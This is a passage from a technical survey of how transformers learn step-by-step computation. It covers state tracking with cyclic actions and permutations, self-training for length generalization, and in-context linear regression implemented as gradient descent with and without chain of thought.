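The ball ends under cup 3 only if both inputs are true, because otherwise every shuffle cancels against its reverse. When both are true, the net effect is a cycle through cups 2, 3 and 5. This cycle has the same form as $\sigma$ and $\tau$, so it can serve as the input to another gate once the cups are renumbered. *Word problems and embedding-obstructions in cellular automata groups on groups* (2025) describes this pair of overlapping three-cycles as a common way to prove the theorem.

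Each gate makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $D$ becomes a list of at most $4^D$ shuffles, the bound given in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012). Circuits in NC1 have logarithmic depth, so the list has polynomial length.

The method fails with four cups, because if you keep building do-and-undo patterns out of the results of earlier ones, the patterns at the third level move no cups. Groups of permutations in which this eventually happens are called solvable, and Barrington's theorem holds for every finite group that is not solvable.

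Barrington's theorem is about the hardest lists, whereas Huang, Wen and colleagues measure accuracy on random ones. The difference matters little for this task, because anything that solves random lists can be used to solve every list. Given any list, we can draw random shuffles $h_0, \dots, h_L$, replace each $g_\ell$ by $h_\ell\, g_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^{-1}$ and start from $h_0(y_0)$. The new list is completely random, and its final value is $h_L(y_L)$, so undoing $h_L$ gives the original answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) draws on a related theorem by Miles and Viola, which implies that if TC0 ≠ NC1, constant-depth circuits also fail on random sequences of the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

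### Learning a single action

The model has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. It treats each clause as a single position with five slots, three for the parts of an action clause and two for a variable and its value. At every step the model predicts the whole next clause. All attention scores start at zero, and the feed-forward weights start as small random numbers.

In the first stage, the model trains on single-step chains. The prompt contains only one action and the start value, so uniform attention gives the feed-forward layer the average of only the two clauses it needs. Training changes only the feed-forward weights, which learn to copy the next variable's name and compute its value. In Kim and Suzuki's parity proof, by contrast, a fixed function did the multiplication.

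For each possible next value, the feed-forward layer has a group of neurons. A neuron has a weight $V(g)$ for every action and a weight $V(y)$ for every value, and for an action $g$ and a current value $y$ its input is essentially

$$\tfrac12 \big( V(g) + V(y) \big).$$

The activation function is a smoothed ReLU that behaves like a high power of its input near zero. A neuron that initially responds slightly more strongly than the others to some pair of an action and a value therefore grows much faster than they do. In the cyclic case, each of the $n^2$ pairs ends up with one neuron of its own.

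As the neuron for $(g, y)$ grows, it also starts to respond to pairs that share only the action or only the value, whose correct answers are different. Gradient descent corrects this by making the neuron's weights for all other actions and values negative. At the end, $V(g)$ and $V(y)$ are both close to $B$, the model's maximum output score, and the other weights are close to $-B$. The neuron's input is then $B$ for the right pair, 0 for a pair with only the right action or only the right value, and $-B$ for a pair with neither.

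### Learning where to look

The second stage freezes the feed-forward weights and trains the attention scores on two-step chains. Suppose the model has just written $b = 0$ in the example. To compute $c$, it needs the action clause $c = b + 5$ and the value clause at its current position, $b = 0$. Both contain the name $b$, so the model can find them by matching names, regardless of their positions.

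At first, attention is uniform, and the model can't select the right action. The link to the right action clause therefore grows first. The link to the current value grows next, because the model would otherwise apply the right action to an outdated value. In the example, it would add 5 to the old value 4 and get 3, when it should add 5 to 0.

The model also has to balance the two links. Let $p$ be the share of attention on the action clause and $v$ the share on the current value. The neuron for the right action and an outdated value gets an input of about $(p - v)B$, and the neuron for the current value and an outdated action gets about $(v - p)B$. If either share becomes too much larger than the other, the score of some wrong answer rises, and the gradient reduces the gap between the shares.

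### Reaching beyond the training length

The feed-forward layer does the same calculation whatever the length of the chain. Attention is what suffers, because a longer prompt contains more clauses that compete for it. If both relevant clauses have a score of $Q$ and the $k$ irrelevant ones have a score of 0, the share of attention that goes to irrelevant clauses is

$$\frac{k}{k + 2e^{Q}} .$$

The last step of a chain of length $L$ has $2L - 2$ irrelevant clauses. With a score of $Q = 4.6$, the share lost to them is 1% at length 2, 16% at length 20 and 62% at length 160. A score of 9.7 would reduce the loss at length 160 to 1%. For a fixed loss, the reachable length is therefore roughly proportional to $e^Q$.

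For cyclic actions, Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that $Q$ grows to a constant times $\log d$, so $e^Q$ is a power of $d$. Here $d$ now stands for the size of the vocabulary, which is mostly variable names. After training on chains of one and two steps, the model solves chains of length up to about $d^{c}$, where $c$ is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. If $c$ were one half, a model with a vocabulary of 10,000 could solve chains of length up to about 100.

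For permutations, the proof shows only that the lost share falls below 1%, however large $d$ is. A chain twice as long has two to three times as many irrelevant clauses, so the model can still solve it (a model trained on length 2 solves length 4, for example), but the guarantee doesn't extend to much longer chains.

Self-training lets the model solve even longer chains. In each round, a frozen copy of the model writes the answers for chains twice as long as those in the previous round. These answers are correct with high probability because the copy can solve chains twice as long as those it was trained on. The model then trains its attention on these answers, which brings the lost share back below 1%, so the next round can double the length again. Starting from a model trained on length 2, eight rounds are enough to solve chains of length 1,024. The number of variable names limits how long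 a chain can be, and reaching that limit takes a number of rounds proportional to $\log d$.

The claim about going beyond TC0 depends on self-training. If the chain's length is fixed, a shallow circuit can easily solve even the permutation task, which becomes hard only as the length grows.

The scheme follows an experimental paper, *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), in which transformers trained on their own answers to arithmetic, maze and string problems. Wrong answers could build up from round to round, which the paper calls an error avalanche, so the researchers filtered the answers by length and majority vote. The theorem requires no filter because each round's answers are guaranteed to be almost always right.

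### The experiments with cyclic actions and permutations

Huang, Wen and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads on chains of length 5. One version used addition modulo 6 (the cyclic group $C_6$), and the other used all 120 permutations of five objects (the group $S_5$). At test time, the models generated each step using their own earlier steps, and a chain counted as correct only if every value in it was right.

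| Training | Longest training chain | Result on longer chains |
|---|---|---|
| $C_6$, correct answers | 5 | Near-perfect up to 160 |
| $S_5$, correct answers | 5 | Fails beyond a small multiple of 5 |
| $S_5$, then three rounds of self-training | 40 | Matches $C_6$ up to 160 |

The self-training rounds used lengths 10, 20 and 40. The last model therefore solved chains four times as long as its longest training chains, more than the doubling the theorem guarantees.

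When the researchers put the action clauses in a random order, the models still attended to the right ones, so they were matching names. On chains of length 10 and 20, the $S_5$ model attended less to the right action clause at later steps, while the $C_6$ model's attention to it stayed fairly steady. Attention to the current value varied more in the $C_6$ model than in the $S_5$ model, but this did not visibly reduce the $C_6$ model's accuracy.

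### Are distractors the reason?

Huang, Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to distractors, their term for other action clauses in the prompt that happen to take the current value $y$ to the same next value $y'$ as the right action. A model that attends to a distractor by mistake still gets the right answer, so training does little to correct the mistake. They point out that $(n-1)!$ permutations take $y$ to $y'$, but only one cyclic action does.

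These counts don't explain the gap by themselves. There are $n!$ permutations in total, so a random one takes $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/n$, as in the cyclic case. In the experiments the chance is one in five for $S_5$ and one in six for $C_6$, a difference hardly big enough to matter. The theorems allow more values in the cyclic case, and so fewer distractors, but the proofs also differ in other ways.

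The first is how the feed-forward layer represents the actions. In the permutation case, a neuron covers all $(n-1)!$ actions that take $y$ to $y'$. For large $n$, its weights are about $2B$ for each of those actions and only $2B/n$ for the value $y$. Each training example changes one action weight and one value weight by the same amount, so the action weights and the value weights keep about the same total, although there are far more actions than values. For five cups, this condition and the requirement that half-right pairs cancel give weights of about $1.55B$ for each of those actions and $0.45B$ for the value. In the cyclic case, there are as many actions as values, and both weights are $B$.

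With lopsided weights, the neuron for the right action and an outdated value gets about $2B(p - v)$, twice as much as in the cyclic case for the same imbalance in attention. The opposite imbalance has very little effect because the value weights are small. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that the gap between the two attention shares shrinks towards zero for cyclic actions, but only that it stays below a small constant for permutations. In the permutation case, the correct answer also gets most of its score from the action clause, and the $S_5$ model's attention to that clause weakened on longer chains.

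Training also stops at different points in the two proofs. $B$ is so large that the loss is already tiny when 1% of the attention is misplaced. In the cyclic proof, training continues long after that, for a number of updates that grows roughly like $d^{C}$, where $C$ is the large constant in $B = C \log d$, and attention keeps getting sharper throughout. In the permutation proof, training stops as soon as the loss falls below a fixed power of $1/d$. More training might sharpen attention there too. Huang, Wen and colleagues say that this is difficult to prove directly, but their paper doesn't rule out that permutations can extend as far as cyclic actions.

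| | Cyclic actions | Permutations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | $n$ | $n!$ |
| Chance that a random action takes $y$ to $y'$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |
| Neuron's weights for action and value, for large $n$ | $B$ and $B$ | $2B$ and $2B/n$ |
| Attention lost after training on length 2 | At most about $d^{-c}$ | Below 1% |
| Length guaranteed after training on length 2 | About $d^{c}$ | 4 |

The difference between TC0 and NC1 doesn't explain the gap either. The theorem for the first family requires only that exactly one action leads from any value to any other. This condition also holds when the value records the arrangement of all five cups instead of the position of one ball, although Huang, Wen and colleagues describe such actions as equivalent to cyclic ones. The task then has 120 values and 120 actions and is as hard as any problem in NC1. For a suitable vocabulary size, the theorem as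 stated still guarantees lengths of about $d^c$.

### What the theorems assume

Huang, Wen and colleagues simplify the model and its training in several ways:

- The model has no position encodings. It can find a clause only by the names in it, which is what lets the same weights work on longer prompts. The parity proofs by Kim and Suzuki and by Wen and colleagues tie the learned computation to fixed positions.
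- Each clause arrives as one vector with a separate section for each slot, so the model never has to assemble a clause from individual tokens. These vectors have $5d$ entries, so the network grows with the vocabulary and therefore with the longest possible chain.
- The two layers train in turn, with the other one frozen. In ordinary training, both change at once.
- The attention matrix has 25 blocks, one for each pair of slots, and 23 of them stay at zero. The two trainable blocks compare the current variable's name with the names in the two slots that matter. Training still has to find the right pattern among $2d^2$ weights, but the designers have chosen which slots to compare.
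- The model's output scores are clipped at $B$, which keeps rare extreme values from disrupting the proof.
- The gradients are exact averages over all possible prompts, so the theorems don't say how many examples training needs.

The theorems also bound the error of each step when all earlier steps are correct. If this error is well below $1/d$, the guarantee extends to whole chains of up to about $d$ steps.

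The last part of the cyclic proof, in the appendix, needs starting weights much smaller than $1/d$, but the main text uses $d^{-1/2}$. Smaller starting weights would probably fix this and make training longer.

The number of cups in the permutation theorem also grows very slowly, in proportion to $\log\log d / \log\log\log d$. Ignoring constant factors, five cups would need a vocabulary of about $10^{144{,}000}$ names, so the evidence for realistic sizes comes from the experiment with $S_5$.

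### Circuits inside trained transformers

Other researchers have trained small transformers on similar tasks without these restrictions and examined what the networks learned. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) used two layers with one attention head each, ordinary learned position encodings and inputs of up to 32 tokens. The tasks were copying bits, computing running parity, and repeatedly replacing a state $s$ with $sx + 1$ modulo 11, where $x$ is the next input. The model reads the input and an end marker, then writes the states one after another.

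They first worked out by hand a circuit that would solve all three tasks, which they call an iteration head:

1. The first attention layer looks up the position of the end marker.
2. The first feed-forward layer subtracts that position from the current one. This gives $t$, the number of the next input to process.
3. The second attention layer fetches input $t$. The latest state is already available, because it is the last token the model wrote.
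4. The second feed-forward layer computes the new state.

Unlike the hand-made network for four-bit parity, an iteration head can handle inputs of different lengths, thanks to the subtraction.

The trained models developed this pattern. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers removed all attention links outside it, but fell to near chance when they removed either of the two main links. They also took a model trained to copy bits and retrained only its second feed-forward layer on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes over the data. The attention layers had learned a retrieval routine that worked for both tasks, so only the update rule had to change.

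Models that trained on the modulo-11 task for 200 passes before switching to parity solved parity after fewer than 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 for models trained on parity alone. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that parity is slow to learn because many different circuits solve it and pull the weights in different directions.

Only some models learned the iteration head. When the vectors were short, the subtraction was hard to learn, and in some models the first layer instead combined each input with the one before it, so the second layer needed to look at only every other position. Even a one-layer transformer could learn to write correct parity chains, so it must have used a different circuit.

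*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied larger models similar to GPT-2. It used three groups with 60 elements each: addition modulo 60, a mixed group that is solvable but in which the order of actions matters, and $A_5$, the 60 even permutations of five objects. The state is the combined effect of all actions so far, so in $A_5$ it records the whole arrangement of the five objects. The first two tasks are in TC0, and the third is as hard as any problem in NC1. Models that wrote out every state learned all three, even for sequences with 100 times as many actions as the model had layers. Without CoT, ordinary transformers failed on long sequences even for the mixed group, although that task is in TC0.

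To find the parts responsible, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different prompt and checked whether the answer changed. Some attention heads carried the next action to the last position, and the late feed-forward layers computed the new state from that action and the previous state. The final feed-forward layer accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct answer's score. The researchers matched 90% of that layer's neurons to a particular next state.

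The models depended on the latest state they had written. Their next prediction was still almost always right if an earlier state was wrong, but it was right only 1.7% of the time if the latest one was wrong. Training on examples with such errors raised that accuracy to 89.6%. The correct previous state was then detectable inside the model, so the model had apparently learned to recover it.

Both studies therefore found that, as in the theorems, attention retrieves what the next step needs and feed-forward layers compute the new state. But each neuron in the cyclic theorem handles one pair of an action and a value, whereas the neurons that Zhang and colleagues found typically respond to many of the 60 pairs that lead to the same next state. The iteration head also finds the next action by its position, while the models in the theorems look for a matching name.

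That last difference may explain why Zhang and colleagues saw little length generalization. They trained models without position encodings on sequences of up to 20 actions and tested them on longer ones:

| Length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with CoT | 99% | 98% | 87% | 53% | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

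In each of these groups, for any two states, exactly one action leads from the first to the second, as in the theorem that guarantees chains of length $d^c$. But the prompts in this experiment had no variable names, so a model had to count the actions it had already used to find the next one, and it had not been trained to count beyond 20. In the LEGO format, the name in the latest clause identifies the next action however long the list is.

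## Linear regression inside the prompt

In the state-tracking task, training teaches the model what each action does, and the prompt only lists the actions. In-context learning (ICL) asks for something different, because the rule itself appears only in the prompt. Theorists mostly study ICL through linear regression. A prompt contains $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ (a list of $d$ numbers) and a label

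$$y_i = w^* \cdot x_i ,$$

where $w^*$ is a list of $d$ hidden weights. In this section, $d$ is the number of hidden weights and $n$ the number of examples. Every prompt has its own $w^*$, so the model has to work it out from the examples.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict the label of a new input from labeled examples in the prompt. They drew the inputs and the hidden weights at random from a normal distribution. The transformers did about as well as least squares, the standard method that picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. Theorists then tried to explain how, both by constructing models and by studying trained ones, as in the work on CoT.

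### Estimators built into the weights

One candidate is gradient descent on an estimate $w$ of the hidden weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_t \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

This is the method that trains neural networks, but here it changes only an estimate that the model computes while it reads the prompt.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single layer of linear attention can take one such step. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores themselves as shares, so the shares can be negative and needn't add up to 1. In the simplest case, each example is one token that holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the estimate starts at 0. The new input $x$ gives example $i$ the score $x_i \cdot x$, and the value is $\eta y_i / n$. The layer's output is then

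$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x),$$

which is exactly the prediction after one gradient step. Stacking $K$ layers gives $K$ steps.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) built four operations (moving, multiplying, dividing and combining numbers) from ordinary transformer layers with softmax attention and feed-forward networks. Chaining these operations produces a gradient step on a single example, with a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to $d$. With a width proportional to $d^2$, the same operations can update the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Solving ridge regression directly requires inverting a matrix, but the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse as each example arrives, using multiplications and one division.

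Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, extended the constructions to many other estimators, including logistic regression. Their transformers use $L+1$ layers to take $L$ approximate gradient steps, and the total error grows only in proportion to $L$. The transformers can also choose between estimators, for example by fitting several to one part of the examples and keeping whichever does best on the rest. The constructions replace softmax with ReLU for technical convenience.

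### What trained models compute

Akyürek and colleagues also trained transformers on regression prompts and compared their predictions with those of standard estimators. With eight hidden weights and no noise in the labels, a 16-layer model agreed closely with least squares. When the prompt had fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fitted them perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the set with the smallest norm. With noisy labels, the model matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

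One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers matched least squares.

These comparisons don't fully identify the algorithm. Gradient descent that starts from 0 and runs for long enough also ends at the smallest weights that fit the examples, so a deep model that matches least squares could be running gradient descent or solving for the weights directly. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained small networks to read intermediate quantities out of the transformer's layers. They recovered the sum of the products $x_i y_i$ from around layer 7 and the estimated weights from around layer 12, the order in which both of their constructions would compute them. The readout had to be nonlinear, though, so the model didn't store these quantities the way the constructions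 do.

Von Oswald and colleagues could compare the weights directly because their models were simpler. After correcting for scale, they found that the weights of a trained linear attention layer matched the hand-constructed ones. The layer's predictions also followed gradient descent on inputs larger than those in training. Deeper linear models did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour fitted a variant of gradient descent in which each layer also transforms the inputs, which speeds up the descent.

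### One layer learns one gradient step

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) explains why a single linear layer ends up with this algorithm, by proving that for normally distributed inputs, any weights with the lowest possible loss make the layer take one gradient step. The proof rewrites the loss as a constant plus the squared distance between the layer's implied estimate and the ridge regression estimate. The layer can't compute the ridge estimate, because it can only add up products of the examples and can't invert a matrix. One gradient step with the right learning rate is the closest it can get. The result also holds for many nonlinear rules, such as labels produced by a random neural network, even though the layer is then taking a gradient step on a linear model that doesn't fit the rule.

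If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer multiplies its step by a fixed matrix that corrects for this. This is called preconditioning.

Mahankali and colleagues' theorem describes the best weights but doesn't show that training finds them. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that, for one linear layer, gradient flow converges to weights with the lowest loss. Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

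Less is known about models with several layers. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that $k$ restricted linear layers can take $k$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, using weights at which the loss is almost flat, so training would barely move them. They didn't prove that training reaches such weights.

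### Writing out successive estimates

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) gives both a construction and a training guarantee for the same task. The model has one linear attention layer and must output the hidden weights $w^*$ instead of the label of a new input. With CoT, it first writes a series of estimates $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and reads them back.

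The model receives each example as a column $(x_i, y_i, 0, 0)$ and each estimate as a column $(0, 0, w, 1)$. It computes the next column from the last one, $z$, and the table of all columns, $Z$:

$$z + \frac{1}{n}\, V Z\, Z^\top W z ,$$

where $V$ and $W$ are the trainable matrices.

In the construction, $W$ turns the column $(0, 0, w, 1)$ into the query $(w, -1, 0, 0)$. The score for example $i$ is then $w \cdot x_i - y_i$, the current estimate's error on that example. Earlier estimates get a score of 0. $V$ turns example $i$ into $-\eta x_i$ in the slot for estimates. The layer adds up these values, weighted by the errors, and adds the result to $w$, which is exactly one gradient step. The scores are usually a mix of positive and negative numbers, and softmax weights can't be negative.

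Suppose there is one hidden weight and the prompt contains $x = 1, 2$ with $y = 3, 6$, so that $w^* = 3$. With a learning rate of 0.2, the model writes:

| Current estimate | Error on $x = 1$ | Error on $x = 2$ | Correction | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −6 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −3 | +0.75 | 2.25 |
| 2.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 | +0.375 | 2.625 |
| 2.625 | −0.375 | −0.75 | +0.1875 | 2.8125 |

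The distance to 3 halves at every step.

Without CoT, the model has to answer after one step from 0. Huang, Wang and Lee prove that the lowest loss again belongs to a single gradient step, with the learning rate

$$\eta^* = \frac{n}{n+d+1} .$$

With two examples and one hidden weight, the rate is 0.5 and the model's answer is 3.75. This is too high because the rate is the one that works best on average over random prompts, and the inputs 1 and 2 are larger than typical.

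The average squared error of one step follows from the formula for the variance of random inputs. With a rate of $\eta$, it is

$$d\left(1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\, \frac{n+d+1}{n}\right),$$

and at the best rate this leaves $d(d+1)/(n+d+1)$. A model that always answers 0 has an average squared error of $d$. With 10 hidden weights and 20 examples, one step therefore reduces the error only from 10 to about 3.5, although 10 examples without noise would be enough to determine the weights exactly.

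If $n$ exceeds $d$ by a logarithmic factor, the error of one step grows almost in proportion to $d$. By writing a number of estimates proportional to $\log d$, the construction brings the error below a power of $1/d$. The construction needs enough examples because gradient descent converges only if the learning rate suits the prompt. In the worked example, the estimates would move further from 3 with each step at any rate above 0.8. This rarely happens when the prompt has many more examples than hidden weights.

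### How training finds the steps

The training data for the CoT model contain the correct gradient descent estimates, all computed with the same rate $\eta$. With teacher forcing, the loss is

$$\frac12 \sum_{i=0}^{k} \big\| \hat w_{i+1} - w_{i+1} \big\|^2 , \qquad w_{k+1} := w^* ,$$

where $\hat w_{i+1}$ is the model's output after the correct estimates $w_0, \dots, w_i$. The last target is the true $w^*$ instead of another gradient step.

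The theorem assumes that $\eta$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, that $n$ exceeds $d$ by logarithmic factors, and that $k$ is proportional to $\log d$. Gradient flow then brings the loss below $\varepsilon$ in a time proportional to $\log d + \log(1/\varepsilon)$, for any $\varepsilon$ down to some power of $1/d$.

The starting weights already have much of the right structure. All blocks of $V$ and $W$ that the construction doesn't use start at zero, and the proof shows that they stay zero. The entry of $W$ that multiplies the labels is fixed at −1. The starting condition lets the proof split the remaining two $d \times d$ blocks into $d$ directions, each described by two numbers. The first, $u$, measures how strongly the current estimate enters the scores, and the second, $v$, sets the size and sign of the correction. The construction has $u = 1$ and $v = -\eta$.

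Both numbers matter. If $u$ were ½ in the worked example, the model would compute its errors as if the estimate were half as large, and the estimates would settle at 6 instead of 3.

The proof has two stages:

1. With very many examples, the directions wouldn't affect one another. With fewer examples they do, but only slightly, so the proof can follow each pair of numbers almost separately. First $u$ rises to nearly 1, and then $v$ settles near $-\eta$.
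2. The small errors left in each direction still add up to a large error when $d$ is large. Huang, Wang and Lee therefore show that the influence between directions shrinks along with these errors. Once the weights are close to the target, the loss falls exponentially.

A second theorem covers test time, when the model works from its own estimates. Gradient descent corrects earlier mistakes, whereas in the parity miniature one wrong state makes all later states wrong. If the model wrote 2 instead of 1.5 as its first estimate in the worked example, it would continue with 2.5 and 2.75 and still approach 3. The theorem also holds for inputs that vary more or less than the training inputs, as long as the learning rate still suits them, and when the model writes more estimates than it saw in training.

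In the experiments, Huang, Wang and Lee used 10 hidden weights, 20 examples and a rate of 0.4, and trained for 750 updates from random starting weights. The trained matrices had the same pattern as the construction, up to a scaling factor that cancels out. This suggests that the special starting point is mainly a convenience for the proof. The loss is half the squared error, so by the formula above the best model without CoT has a loss of about 1.8. With 10 written estimates the loss came close to zero, and it fell further as the number of estimates rose to 40.

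In the theorem, the training data contain every step of repeated gradient descent, and the model learns to copy the procedure rather than discover it. The loss is an exact average over all possible prompts, and Huang, Wang and Lee leave open how many training prompts a model needs.

The advantage comes from applying the same layer repeatedly, and writing a chain of thought is one way to do that. In the longer version of their paper, Huang, Wang and Lee prove a similar result for looped transformers, which apply the same layer several times before giving an answer. Each "token" in the CoT they study is also a vector of $d$ exact numbers, so it is closer to continuous CoT than to text.

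### When more steps increase the error

A model trained on finitely many prompts learns a slightly wrong update, and repeating the update can amplify the error. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, calculate when this happens on the same task. They train a linear attention layer to reach $w^*$ in one step, then apply it repeatedly at test time.

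This wouldn't work in Huang, Wang and Lee's model without CoT. Its starting estimate is always 0, so it never learns to use any other estimate. Takanami and Pehlevan avoid the problem by fixing the weights that read the current estimate, so training changes only one $d \times d$ matrix.

They let $d$, the number of examples $n$ and the number of training tasks $M$ all grow in fixed proportions. The outcome depends mainly on $n/d$ and $M/d$:

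- If there are too few training tasks, the error falls at first and then grows without limit. The best number of steps gets larger as $M$ approaches a critical value.
- If there are enough tasks but fewer examples than hidden weights, the error settles above zero, because the examples don't determine all the weights. With half as many examples as weights, at least half of the squared error remains.
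- If there are enough tasks and more examples than weights, the error falls exponentially. With unlimited tasks, no noise and four examples per weight, each step multiplies the squared error by about 0.64 in the long run.

Their formula for the critical number of tasks implies that adding examples can make a stable process unstable. Without noise, the model needs 6 tasks per hidden weight if $n = d/2$ and 3.5 if $n = 2d$, but about 38 if $n = 1.1d$. The derivation relies on one condition that Takanami and Pehlevan checked numerically but didn't prove.

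They also trained all the weights of linear and softmax attention models with 50 hidden weights, starting from random estimates. Both models showed the same three patterns, although the error fell more slowly with softmax.

The number of distinct training tasks also matters without CoT. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) found that as this number grows, there is a sharp transition from a model that tends to memorise the training tasks to one that learns to solve new tasks from the prompt.

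### Training a neural network inside the prompt

Gradient descent can also fit models more complicated than a list of weights. *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) constructs transformers that train a small neural network on the prompt's examples. The construction uses $(2N+4)L$ transformer layers for $L$ gradient steps on a network with $N$ layers, so 10 steps on a six-layer network take 160 layers. In tests with networks of three, four and six layers, ICL performed as well as training the network directly.

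*Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent* (Chen, Ganti and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any number of gradient steps on a network of any size by using the chain of thought as its working space. Another summary of the paper describes the transformer as having only one layer.

Training a network involves a forward pass, which computes its outputs, and a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. A one-pass transformer must carry every intermediate result through all its layers in case a later update uses it. Chen, Ganti and colleagues' construction uses a mask that changes from step to step to restrict attention to the tokens used in the current calculation. This reduces the computation by a factor proportional to $N$ compared with Wu and colleagues' construction.

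### Do real language models use gradient descent?

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence learn in context by gradient descent, but they expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) disputes that the evidence applies to language models. The earlier experiments trained models directly on prompts full of regression examples, whereas language models learn from ordinary text and develop ICL in the process. The paper also argues that the hand-made weights have properties that real models' weights lack, and that the order of the examples affects ICL differently than it affects gradient descent. A gradient step on all the examples adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference, while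 gradient descent on one example at a time depends on the order in a different way from ICL. In tests on the language model LLaMA-7B, ICL and gradient descent also changed the model's output probabilities differently.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) casts doubt on some of the evidence from real models that in-context learning (ICL) resembles gradient descent. Earlier work had compared the internal changes caused by examples in the prompt with those caused by training on the same examples. Untrained models, which can't learn in context, got similar scores on these comparisons. The paper also points out that in ordinary gradient descent, the update to an early layer depends on all the later layers, whereas in ICL an early layer runs before the later ones. A version of gradient descent without this dependence on later layers resembled ICL more closely.

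*In-Context Learning Behaves as a Greedy Layer-Wise Gradient Descent Algorithm* (Chen et al., 2024) shows that in a single attention layer without softmax, a prompt has the same effect as one gradient step on a particular dataset, whatever the layer's weights are. With several layers, in-context learning resembles training each layer in turn. The analysis also covers the causal mask, which many earlier comparisons left out.

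This answers the objection that the equivalence needs specially chosen weights. But an equivalence that holds for any weights also holds for a layer that can't do the task, so it can't explain why a trained model succeeds. Explaining that requires showing that the dataset and the step are useful for the task, as Mahankali and colleagues did for regression with one linear layer.

The regression experiments give limited support to the broad hypothesis. One linear layer learns a gradient step, but deeper models do better than plain gradient descent, and their predictions are consistent with several algorithms. Whether the hypothesis holds for language models remains open. Huang, Wang and Lee's theorem doesn't depend on the answer, because their training data contain the gradient steps. For the same reason, the theorem gives no evidence that a language model's written reasoning is a form of gradient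 descent.

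## Multi-step tasks taught by worked examples in the prompt

A regression prompt contains examples of a single rule. Many tasks chain several rules together, and the examples can also show the results in between. A direct prompt lists only inputs and answers, such as 3 → 7, and a stepwise prompt lists whole chains, such as 3 → 6 → 7. With $K$ steps, the task is

$$z_k = f_k(z_{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

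where $z_0$ is the input and $z_K$ is the answer. The functions can change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to pick up all of them from the examples. A model that writes out $z_1$, $z_2$ and so on can learn one function at a time. Chain-of-thought (CoT) then amounts to in-context learning (ICL) repeated once per step.

### Filtering the prompt and fitting one step

Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought*, constructed a transformer that works this way. The hidden rule is a small neural network, and every prompt uses a new one. In the two-step case it computes

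$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad y = v \cdot s,$$

where $x$ has $d$ numbers and $s$ has $m$, one for each hidden unit. A stepwise example shows $x$, $s$ and $y$.

The theorem covers networks with any number of layers. It replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to 0, so that the model can undo it. To compute step $k$, the transformer does the following:

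1. It keeps the inputs and outputs of step $k$ in every example, along with the query's latest result, and sets everything else to 0.
2. It undoes the leaky ReLU on the outputs. Each hidden unit is now a linear regression problem.
3. It fits the weights by gradient descent, applies them to the query's latest result and writes down the next one.

The filter in the first item takes seven layers, however many examples the prompt contains. It mainly works out which step comes next. The position encodings number the tokens within each example and mark the query's tokens with a 1 and all others with a 0. With ten two-step examples and a query that already has its first result, the prompt has 32 tokens, and an attention step that averages the marks gives 2/32. Another attention step finds the number of tokens, $N$. It gives position $j$ a score of $\ln j$, which softmax turns into a weight proportional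 to $j$, so the average position is $(2N+1)/3$. The model recovers $N = 32$ from this average and multiplies it by 2/32 to get 2, so it keeps the tokens numbered 2 and 3 in each example.

For the regression part, Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues assume a transformer that can run gradient descent on the prompt's examples, as earlier constructions do, instead of constructing one themselves. The number of gradient steps grows with the square of the inputs' condition number, which measures how unevenly the inputs cover different directions. Their transformer has no causal mask, so every position can draw on the whole prompt.

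### How many examples the steps save

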